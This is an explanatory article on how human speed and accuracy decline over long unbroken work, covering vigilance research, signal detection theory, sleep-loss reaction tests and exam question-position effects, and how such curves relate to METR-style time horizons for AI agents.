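# How human performance falls on long unbroken tasks, and how the human curves are compared with AI agents

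## What decline over time can mean, and how it is measured

Research on prolonged work studies how a person's speed, accuracy and persistence change as the work goes on without a break. People usually slow down, make more mistakes and correct fewer of them, a pattern psychologists call mental fatigue. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin was the first to try to chart how it develops within a task. It soon became clear that there was no typical curve, according to *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* (de Jong, Bonvanie and colleagues, 2020). A cash reward or a cup of coffee can hold off the decline.

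The subject has recently gained a second use. Organisations that test AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor) now state an agent's ability as a length of human working time, which invites comparison with how people perform over the same length of time. Both uses require knowing how well a person who is good at an hour of work performs over eight unbroken hours. The answer depends on what is meant by "eight hours" and by performing well.

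### Four quantities that go by the name of time

Time on task is how long a person has been working without a break. De Jong and colleagues logged the keystrokes of 22 university office workers for six weeks and kept only stretches of unbroken typing lasting at least 45 minutes. Over two hours of continuous typing, the share of keystrokes that were backspaces rose by about 1.6 percentage points in both the morning and the afternoon. Typing speed held steady in the morning, so timing alone would have shown no decline then, but in the afternoon the gap between keystrokes lengthened by about 12 milliseconds.

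Position in a sequence is an item's place in a series, such as the fortieth question of an examination or the tenth case on a judge's list. It usually rises with time on task, but a candidate who hurries reaches the late questions in less time. Unless someone has shuffled the order, the late items may also differ from the early ones.

Hours on duty and hours awake keep accumulating through breaks and changes of activity, so a nurse ten hours into a shift may have started the current task five minutes ago. Marando, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time on task, sleep deprivation, and time of day*, separated time on task from time awake in the same people. They kept 21 young adults awake for 62 hours and had them drive a dull simulated country road for 30 minutes every eight hours. Each drive consisted of two comparable 15-minute loops. Drivers strayed further from their line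 in the second loop than in the first, which is an effect of time on task. Lost sleep and time of day affected every driving measure. Mean crashes rose from 0.1 at 9 a.m. on the first day to 46.7 at 9 a.m. on the third, then fell to 18.2 at 5 p.m. that day, although the drivers had been awake eight hours longer. Performance does not fall steadily with hours awake because it also depends on the body clock.

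De Jong and colleagues cite earlier findings that a short break reverses the effect of time on task, but that only a night's sleep reverses the effect of the time of day.

The last quantity, task length, is how long a skilled person needs to finish a task. It describes the task, not the state of the worker. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI agents, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. If a mathematician works through eight such problems in a day, the time on task is eight hours, but the task length is still one hour.

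Only time on task, position and hours on duty can show directly that people tire, because a researcher can watch the same people do the same kind of thing early and late. A curve over task length has a different task at every point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes a three-second task, which is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, and an eight-hour task, which is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster by rewriting its core for graphics processors. Many people who can do the first could not do the second even when fully rested. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a falling curve over task length may reflect only the added difficulty.

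A curve of success against task length can be read as decline over time if a short task is equivalent to the opening stretch of a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and tested it on AI models, where the test is easy to run. The task was a chain of 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps, with the short chain identical to the first half of the long one. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The longer task therefore lowered success on the same steps by 15.5 percentage points, with time on task held fixed. In a follow-up on the same model, the largest part of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which were there from the start. People may or may not behave the same way.

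A decline over time on task is better evidence of fatigue, though still not proof. In sufficiently complex tasks, according to *Differential effects of prolonged work on performance measures in self-paced speed tests*, improvement through practice can cancel or outweigh the effect of fatigue, so a flat curve may conceal both. Researchers also can't check independently whether a decline reflects fatigue, because no established measure of a person's fatigue exists, according to *Beyond the time-on-task*, a study of drivers' brain activity. The study notes that researchers typically interpret the last part of a long session as the fatigued part, which comes close to assuming the fatigue they set out to show.

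### Success, survival and hazard

The simplest measure of performance on a task is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet the task's standard. When a task has no obvious standard, someone has to choose a pass mark, and a stricter mark lowers the success rate even if the work is the same.

Researchers borrow from medical statistics to describe how success declines over time. *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for medical researchers, defines the survival probability as the chance that an individual survives from a starting point, such as a cancer diagnosis, to a given later time. The hazard is the rate at which an event, such as death, occurs among those who have survived to that time. When the event is failure at a task, the survival curve plots the probability of not yet having failed, and the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure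 so far.

Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a mistake that ruins the job. The chance of getting through two hours is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of getting through eight is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. The worker will fail at an eight-hour job more often than not. Fatigue isn't the cause, because a worker who reaches the eighth hour is no more likely to make such a mistake then than in the first.

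Now let the worker tire, so that the chance of getting through the hour starts at 90% and drops by two points every hour.

| Hour | Steady worker: chance of getting through this hour | Steady worker: chance of no failure so far | Tiring worker: chance of getting through this hour | Tiring worker: chance of no failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 88% | 79% |
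| 4 | 90% | 66% | 84% | 57% |
| 6 | 90% | 53% | 80% | 38% |
| 8 | 90% | 43% | 76% | 22% |

Both survival curves fall, but the steady worker's hazard rate stays at 10% an hour while the tiring worker's climbs from 10% to 24%. Fatigue here means a rising hazard rate. A falling survival curve is not evidence of fatigue, since the steady worker's curve falls too. In the table, the two workers' survival differs by only two percentage points after two hours, and it would take thousands of attempts to tell them apart, which suggests why fatigue is hard to catch early.

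A constant hazard rate can be summarized by its half-life, the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. For the steady worker it is ln 0.5 / ln 0.9, or about 6.6 hours. As with a radioactive atom, the chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on the time already passed, so a worker who has gone 6.6 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 6.6. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the half-life to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His rule of thumb is that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success (66% at four hours and 43% at eight, in the table). Ord also explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot just do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work, its chance of succeeding at both Monday's and Tuesday's is only 25%.

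This arithmetic assumes that one failure ruins the whole job, but much human work can tolerate some errors. If the steady worker took an exam and got a tenth of the answers wrong every hour, the score would be 90% in both the first hour and the eighth, even though the chance of a flawless paper would be almost zero by then. People also correct their mistakes, as the typists did with their backspace keys. The same steady worker's curve can therefore be flat in a study that reports average accuracy and steep in one that reports completed jobs.

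### What pooling does to a curve

The curves so far describe a single worker. Published curves nearly always pool many people, many tasks or both, which changes their shape. In a group where some people are more reliable than others, but each has a constant hazard rate, the unreliable ones fail early. Those still working after several hours are mostly the reliable ones, so failures become rarer and the group seems to improve, even though no individual has changed. This is called the mixture effect. It can also hide fatigue, because the pooled hazard rate can fall even while everyone's own rate slowly rises.

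Tasks are mixed in the same way as people, because some are easier per minute than others. Ord noted this in a footnote in 2025, while proposing that each AI agent had a roughly constant hazard rate. He gave up that proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining rate for every model examined. Zhao objects that pooling the tasks may produce the decline. A success curve over task length of the kind Hamilton fitted is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay level or rise within individual tasks, and more data of the same kind would not settle which.

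### The 50% time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent, or a group of people, is predicted to succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt cannot dominate. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve of the form

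p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t the task length and β the steepness of the fall. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Measuring AI models in human time gives one scale for very different tasks and very different models. Ordinary benchmarks contain tasks of similar difficulty, and AI models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all within a few years, after which the scores are not very informative. Using human time, Kwa and colleagues could place GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of AI models relevant to AI research were also getting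 harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, stresses that the unit is easy to grasp, but warns that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though the name misleads many readers into thinking that the agent works for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is largely an average over tasks the agent can do and tasks it cannot, rather than an even chance on each task. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

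The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI agents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside programming, difficulty for humans and difficulty for agents match even less closely. Of the tasks that people rate as easy in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of everyday computer use, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

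METR estimates task length from successful attempts alone. METR researcher David Rein argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that a success shows that someone can do the task in a certain time, whereas a failure may show very little. A baseliner, METR's term for a person paid to attempt a task for comparison with AI, may never have used the one tool that the task requires. Others get bored, or quit early to move on to tasks where a bonus for success looks more likely. METR's baseliners, like its AI agents, succeed less often on longer tasks, and any of these causes could contribute to the human decline even if nobody gets tired.

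## Watching for rare signals: the clock test, its successors and momentary lapses

A decline in performance over time is easiest to interpret when the task does not get harder. Watch-keeping comes close to that condition. The watcher looks or listens for a rare event, and the signals are the same in the second hour as in the first. If people catch fewer of them in the second hour, the change must be in the people. Psychologists call this fall in detection, or the slowing of responses that often goes with it, the vigilance decrement. After some 75 years of experiments, they still disagree about what declines and why.

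### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although the radar observers were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more of the blips that indicated submarines as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of the research. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The practical question was how long a radar shift should last.

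In work published in 1948, Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes it as a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in every 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements, the pointer moved twice the usual distance. Participants' only task was to report these double steps. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

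Participants missed many more double steps after the first half-hour, and they did not recover while the watch lasted. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. People who took the half-hour break performed as well afterward as they had at the start.

Two more groups watched the clock for two hours while attending to something else. One group was also waiting for instructions by telephone. The waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and encouraged them to try harder. The other group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

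In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude from Mackworth's work that an interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or even abolish the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone message was itself an exhortation, so it fits that conclusion only if its effect came from the interruption.

Later experiments found more ways to reduce the decline. In one that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched Mackworth's clock and also pressed a button in response to occasional flashes of light. Over time they detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. Stimulants can also slow or prevent the decline, while alcohol and lack of sleep speed it up. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine each reversed a similar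 decline in rats, and caffeine reduced one in jumping spiders.

### How quickly watchers decline

Most of the loss comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal stayed in one place, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when the signal moved or made the eyes move, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as declining attention. Mackworth's pointer was a moving signal, so the clock test may exaggerate how much attention alone declines. In a later analysis, cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Teichner found that at least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes.

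If each signal counts as a chance to fail, the hazard rate climbs quickly at first and then levels off. A watcher performs clearly worse at 90 minutes than at five, but only a little worse than at 40. Extending the slope of the first half-hour over a whole working day would therefore predict a collapse, but the two-hour watches show no sign of one. A researcher who compared only the second hour with the third would find little decline and might wrongly conclude that people don't tire at this work.

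Teichner considered the evidence weak, including the studies in the pool, and called the decline "more presumed than established". Researchers typically averaged detections over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which blurs the part of the curve that changes fastest. They rarely measured how well a fresh observer could detect the same signal, and in some studies people did far better during the watch than in the test beforehand. Participants also had very little practice. Teichner, who had often served as a subject, suspected that practice makes people better at watching but less willing to do it.

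Detection is also poorer, and declines faster, when non-signal events come at a high rate, such as 30 a minute instead of five, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing lowers performance too. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people use the gaps between regularly spaced events as short rests, and an unpredictable schedule takes those rests away. Listeners generally perform better than people who watch a screen, partly because watchers can look away. When experimenters made it impossible to look away from the display, watchers detected signals about as well as listeners.

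### Missed signals and unreported signals

An observer can miss a signal because it looked no different from everything else, or because it looked slightly different and the observer decided not to report it. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that each event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Signals give more evidence on average than other events, but the ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting one that was not there is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from everything else.

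Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. A higher c means greater reluctance to report a signal. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose an inspector checks 1,100 parts every half-hour, 100 of them flawed. In the first half-hour the inspector catches 84 flawed parts and wrongly rejects 159 sound ones. Later the inspector catches fewer flawed parts, and three changes could explain the drop.

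| | Flawed parts caught (of 100) | Sound parts rejected (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 84 | 159 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69 | 67 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 69 | 309 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, with attention elsewhere a fifth of the time | 67 | 127 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The inspector catches almost the same number of flawed parts in all three later cases, so a study that records only detections cannot tell them apart. The cases differ in false alarms, which fall when the inspector becomes more cautious and rise when the inspector becomes less able to tell flawed parts from good ones. The last row is harder to interpret because the inspector stops looking for a fifth of the time and so makes fewer responses of every kind. The formulas represent this as a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed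 while the inspector was looking. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, the year signal detection theory entered published vigilance research.

The first results conflicted. Broadbent and Gregory found in 1963 that observers became more cautious over a watch but lost no sensitivity, though detections did not fall in that experiment. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for a brief pause in a moving clock hand and found a clear loss of sensitivity. The loss appeared even when observers were forced to choose, which ruled out any effect of their readiness to report. By 1977 the psychologist John Swets judged that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as time passed. He considered a loss of sensitivity unlikely in a typical experiment and put it at about 20% where it occurred.

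Raja Parasuraman proposed a way to predict which result an experiment would give. Some tasks require the observer to compare an event with a remembered standard, such as deciding whether a tone is louder than usual. Other tasks present all the necessary information at once, such as deciding whether a burst of noise contains a tone. Parasuraman tested both types at 15 and at 30 events a minute, over three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which indicates that people grew more cautious, but sensitivity fell only when they compared tones from memory at the faster rate.

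Judi See and colleagues contradicted this account in 1995. They analyzed 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions, and calculated how far sensitivity fell between the first and last periods of each watch. According to the figures reproduced by Klein and Feltmate, sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average standardized effect of 0.71, fairly large for a psychological experiment. The effect was 0.72 when observers compared physical stimuli, such as lights and tones, from memory at a fast rate, as Parasuraman would have predicted. But it was 0.91 for physical stimuli in slow tasks with everything in view, where Parasuraman expected no loss, though only seven conditions were of this kind. See and colleagues concluded that observers do become worse at telling signals from non-signals in many kinds of watch.

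In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact of easy tasks in which people hardly ever raise a false alarm. For example, an observer might at first catch 95% of signals and make one false alarm per 1,000 non-signals, then grow more cautious and catch 84% with about one false alarm per 10,000. The observer's true sensitivity stays at 4.7. But in a short block of 75 non-signals, the researcher will usually count no false alarms, early or late. Sensitivity can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers substitute a small value such as 1%. The calculated sensitivity then drops from 4.0 to 3.3, which makes the observer's caution look like a loss of ability.

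Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. One group saw these targets among the names of everyday objects. A second group also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which were as common as the targets and drew more false alarms. Sensitivity calculated from all responses fell in both groups. When the researchers looked only at targets and lures, people still grew more cautious but their sensitivity no longer fell.

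The experiment shows that the artefact is real, but it cannot show how much of the older evidence the artefact explains. Klein and Feltmate agree with critics that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature, and they point out that the paper's title limits its claim to "modern" tasks, which tend to be short and easy. They think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result, for example, does not depend on counting rare false alarms.

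A newer method avoids this problem by varying the strength of the signal and plotting detection against strength. Caution shifts the curve towards stronger signals, lower sensitivity flattens it, and inattention makes people miss even obvious signals. One experiment using this method found credible evidence of all three changes between the early and late parts of a watch. Other researchers applied it to a much larger data set and found evidence of lapses, moments when people failed to respond at all, rather than of lower sensitivity. Increasing caution is therefore the best-established change, and some of what earlier researchers counted as lower sensitivity was probably brief lapses of attention.

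Observers can become more cautious without getting tired. Before the watch, they usually practise with signals that come much more often than they will later. They therefore expect and report too many at first, then adjust as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate summarize an analysis of 30 published studies. It found strong support for this account: people initially responded more often than signals appeared, then moved towards one response per signal. To the extent that this explains the falling curve, the decline reflects learning and should be smaller in observers who know the true signal rate from the start.

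### Ten minutes at a reaction timer

Brief losses of attention are easier to measure when the task requires frequent responses. The psychomotor vigilance test, which the sleep researcher David Dinges introduced in 1985, typically takes ten minutes. A timer starts on a display at unpredictable moments, and the person presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. A lapse is a missed or greatly delayed response by someone who is able to respond, and researchers usually count any response that takes 500 milliseconds or more as one. The test requires almost no learning, so improvement with practice is unlikely to hide a decline.

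Lapses increase with time on task, and lost sleep makes the increase steeper. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* compared three groups at the beginning and end of a working week: people who built up a sleep debt, people who built one up but took naps, and a control group. On Monday all three had more lapses late in the test than early, with no difference between them. On Friday both short-sleeping groups still matched the control group over the first ten minutes but had significantly more lapses in the last ten. A very short test could miss an impairment like this, although three-minute versions do detect more severe sleep loss.

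Lapses also become more frequent each day when people sleep too little. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared a group sleeping five hours a night with a group sleeping six and a half. In the first week, lapses increased at practically the same rate in both groups. In the second week, the rate of increase barely changed in the six-and-a-half-hour group but rose to more than two and a half times its first-week value in the five-hour group.

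In the second week, the spread of the five-hour group's reaction times grew more than twice as fast as the median. This fits a hypothesis of Dinges's, which the *Foreword* to a collection of papers in his honour calls influential. The hypothesis is that the processes that bring on sleep keep interfering with a person's ability to stay alert, which makes attention unstable. A tired person can respond normally at one moment and not at all the next. An average reaction time hides this pattern, which matters most in work where a single long delay can cause an accident.

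In *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, participants had more lapses the longer they had been awake, and more with each of three successive cycles of insufficient sleep and disrupted body clocks. Older participants had fewer lapses than young ones, a difference already present about three hours after waking.

Differences between individuals are larger still. *Inter-Individual Differences in Neurobehavioural Impairment following Sleep Restriction* tested 43 young adults after short sleep, two hours after they woke. They averaged 4.3 lapses in ten minutes, but 16 of them had none and the worst had 21. Those without lapses had gone to bed at about the same clock time as those with four or more, but later relative to their own body clocks. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction* tested only 15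 young men, but also found large changes in lapses among the more vulnerable and no significant change among the less vulnerable. Because of this mixture effect, a group average that climbs steadily through a week of short nights can combine people who deteriorate badly with others who hardly change.

### Why attention falls

The oldest current explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource. In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that close attention to a dull display takes effort, contrary to the common impression that monitoring is easy, and drains the resource faster than a person can replenish it. People report stress and fatigue after a watch. The decline is also generally steeper when the discrimination is harder or events come faster, as expected if harder work drains more of the resource. Training results also fit this explanation. Fisk and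 Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials until detection became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session, whereas tasks that still needed deliberate attention showed the usual decline.

If a resource runs out, rest should restore it better than a change of activity. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a visual watch with either complete rest or other tasks, such as watching for letters and digits, and found that complete rest restored performance best. The effect of Mackworth's half-hour break is also consistent with this.

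The telephone message is harder to reconcile with depletion, because participants got no rest but their detection improved immediately. No one has identified the resource that is supposed to run out, either. Defenders of the theory presume that it is physiological, but they infer how much is left from the same performance it is supposed to explain.

A rival view holds that watch-keeping demands too little, with so few signals to hold people's attention that their minds wander. The best support comes from experiments by Adams and colleagues, in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which might produce a signal, in sessions of up to several hours. Performance declined little or not at all, though people missed many signals throughout. If effort drained a resource, monitoring so many sources should have exhausted it sooner. The view also fits the evidence that people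 sometimes fail to respond at all, because a person whose mind is elsewhere will miss obvious signals as well as faint ones.

But boredom cannot explain why faster and more difficult tasks usually bring steeper declines, or why the well-practised observers in Fisk and Schneider's experiment declined least, even though the work had become easiest for them. Crowded displays do not always help either. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection fell from the first signal onward. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands help only up to a fairly low level, after which performance worsens and the decline returns.

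Mind-wandering is also difficult to measure. In one popular test, people watch a stream of digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing at a 3 is supposed to indicate mind-wandering, and people who make more of these errors report more slips of attention in everyday life. Skinner and Giesbrecht object that the test also measures the ability to hold back a habitual response. They add that mind-wandering is not quite the same as inattention, since some wandering thoughts concern the task.

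In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that performance falls because people's priorities change, not because anything runs out. Attention given to one task is unavailable for others, so every minute at the clock has an opportunity cost. Early in a watch the task gets most of a person's attention, but as time passes with little to show for it, other concerns gain priority and attention shifts to them. This model easily explains the effect of the telephone call, along with experiments in which rewards for good performance improved vigilance. It can also explain mind-wandering, as one of the things to which people shift their attention. Its weakness is that researchers can attribute almost any result to a shift in priorities afterwards, unless they specify beforehand what should cause one.

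*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) describes a test that could distinguish depletion from explanations based on redirected attention. Telling people how well they are doing might make them try harder and so raise their performance throughout the task. But if a resource is draining away, feedback cannot refill it, so performance should fall as steeply with feedback as without it. If the decline comes from redirected attention, feedback could make it less steep.

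Participants saw a character flash for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Each block of 90 characters contained 15 zeros. Both groups rested for ten seconds after each block, while one saw an accuracy score and the other saw only a countdown. In the first experiment, with 595 students and a nine-minute task, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations without feedback and did not fall measurably with it. Part of this difference arose because the feedback group improved after its first score. From the second block to the last, sensitivity fell in both groups, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it.

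The second experiment doubled the task to 18 minutes, with 99 students. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Across the two groups, false alarms rose slightly as hits fell. Growing caution alone would not produce that pattern, so the decline does not look like the artefact that Thomson and colleagues described. The result is evidence against the idea that a draining resource explains the whole decline, but it could still explain part of it, because the students with feedback also got worse. A defender of depletion could also argue that the scores taught people to do the task with less effort, and so to drain the resource more slowly.

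The effect disappeared in a third experiment, in which 281 students at another university did almost the same 18-minute task with feedback throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. All three groups declined, and feedback made no significant difference to how well they did or how fast they got worse. Their own ratings of motivation also fell by similar amounts in each group. These students were better at the task from the start than those in the earlier experiments. Robison and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of who was in the samples, and they credit feedback and cognitive ability jointly in their title. Earlier research was similarly mixed. Feedback flattened the decline in many experiments, only raised the general level of performance in others, and had no effect in a few. Even false feedback helped in some experiments, which suggests that the benefit does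 not depend entirely on the information in the feedback.

The opportunity-cost model better explains why a telephone call or a score can help without any rest. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the evidence, and the steeper declines in faster and harder tasks still favour the view that sustained effort itself contributes. Low motivation cannot fully explain the decline either. Robison and colleagues tested students earning course credit, who had little to lose by letting their minds drift. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay had much more at stake, because they were hunting submarines that sank Allied ships, yet they also missed more as the flight went on.

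## Long examinations: accuracy by question position

Taking a long exam is more demanding than watching for a signal. Candidates read, calculate and reason for hours, and the result can decide which university they attend. Every answer is recorded, so researchers can track accuracy from the first question to the last. But if the later questions are harder, accuracy will fall even among candidates who aren't tired.

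Shuffling the questions solves this problem, and few other methods control the difficulty of real mental work so well. Some exam authorities print several booklets with the same questions in different orders and hand them out at random, partly to prevent cheating, so a given question comes early for some candidates and late for others. The groups differ in ability only by chance and the question is identical, so a consistent gap in accuracy must come from the question's position.

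### Comparing each question with itself

Suppose an exam includes an easy, a medium and a hard question, and two booklets put them in different places.

| Question | Place in booklet A | Correct in booklet A | Place in booklet B | Correct in booklet B | Change per ten places later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 79% | 50 | 75% | −1 point |
| Medium | 50 | 55% | 90 | 51% | −1 point |
| Hard | 90 | 31% | 10 | 39% | −1 point |

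In booklet A alone, accuracy drops by 48 points between positions 10 and 90. Comparing each question with itself at those two positions gives a drop of only 8 points. The other 40 points arise because the hard question comes last in booklet A.

Real questions don't agree so neatly, so researchers fit a regression of the form

C = q + sP

where C is the share of candidates who answer a question correctly in a given booklet, P is the question's place in that booklet, q is a separate baseline for each question, and s is the change in accuracy for each place later. Because every question has its own baseline, differences in difficulty cannot affect s. Only questions that change places between booklets help to estimate it, and those that move farthest count most.

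### A two-day exam in Brazil

In *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital*, Reyes (2024) applied this method to about 15 million high-school students who took Brazil's national university entrance exam between 2009 and 2016. The exam has 180 multiple-choice questions and an essay, over two consecutive days. Candidates have four and a half hours on the first day and five and a half on the second, with no scheduled breaks. Each day they receive one of four booklets at random.

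Candidates got about 45% of the earliest questions right and about 24% of the last ones. A straight line fitted to the raw results falls by 21.4 percentage points over each day, but when Reyes compared results on the same question at different positions, the drop was 7.2 points. Harder questions later in the day therefore explain about two thirds of the apparent decline.

Accuracy falls on average by about one percentage point every 12 questions, or every 36 minutes if candidates spend the same time on each, but the size of the effect varies from question to question. One natural science question was in position 46 in one booklet, where 40.8% of candidates got it right, and in position 87 in another, where 29.9% did. That drop of 10.9 percentage points over 41 positions is more than three times the average rate.

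The figure for a whole day is partly an extrapolation. The booklets shuffle questions only within a subject, and each subject has 45 questions, so no question can move more than 44 places. Reyes multiplied the loss per place by the number of questions in a day, which is correct only if accuracy falls at a steady rate. A different calculation suggests that it roughly does. Reyes estimated each question's difficulty, mainly from the answers of people who had already left school, and adjusted the results for it. Accuracy then fell in nearly a straight line, by between five and six points a day. These candidates kept losing accuracy at about the same pace for hours, whereas people watching for rare signals decline mostly in the first half-hour.

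When accuracy falls 7.2 points from a starting level of 45%, the hazard rate (the chance of a wrong answer) rises from 55% to about 62%, or by roughly an eighth. But candidates presumably could not have answered many of the questions they got wrong even when fresh. Among mistakes that a fresh candidate would have avoided, the proportional rise could be much larger. The exam results are therefore a poor guide to how quickly errors would increase in a skilled worker who rarely makes any.

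Running short of time could produce the same pattern. Reyes argues against this explanation on the grounds that very few candidates left questions unanswered, and that accuracy also declined in the first half of each day, when time was probably not pressing. The lack of blanks is weak evidence, because candidates who are nearly out of time can still guess at multiple-choice questions, but the early decline is hard to attribute to time pressure. Candidates can also answer in any order, so a question's printed position only roughly indicates when they reached it. This probably makes the estimated decline too small.

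The decline varies widely between students. Reyes fitted a separate slope for each student and, after allowing for statistical noise, found an average decline of 5.8 points with a standard deviation of 8.8. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about a quarter of students hold steady or improve over the day. A student's measured decline is also not very stable. Its correlation was only 0.14 between the two days of the exam and 0.30 from one year to the next among students who retook it. The correlations for ability, measured as accuracy at the start of the day, were 0.61 and 0.77.

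Reyes calls a student's resistance to decline "cognitive endurance" and found that it predicts success years later, even though the measure is noisy. Among people with similar ability and backgrounds, a one-standard-deviation increase in endurance was associated with 5.4% higher wages, compared with 15.4% for the same increase in ability. Poorer students had less endurance than richer students of the same ability, so longer exams put them at a greater disadvantage. In Reyes's simulation, halving the exam narrowed the score gap between richer and poorer students by more than a quarter.

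### Shorter tests, and exams without a decline

The same method works on international school tests. PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, tests 15-year-olds in more than 60 countries and randomly varies the order of the material. Borghans and Schils (2012), in *The Leaning Tower of Pisa*, used that variation to study how performance changes during the test and to split scores into a cognitive and a noncognitive part. Balart, Oosterveen and Webbink (2018), in *Test scores, noncognitive skills and economic growth*, separated each country's starting performance from its later decline. According to Reyes, they found that a country's average decline helps predict its economic growth.

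In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy among students from poorer backgrounds in the global PISA sample fell by 25% in relative terms between the beginning and end of the test. The pattern was similar when they counted only questions students had attempted, so unfinished papers do not explain it.

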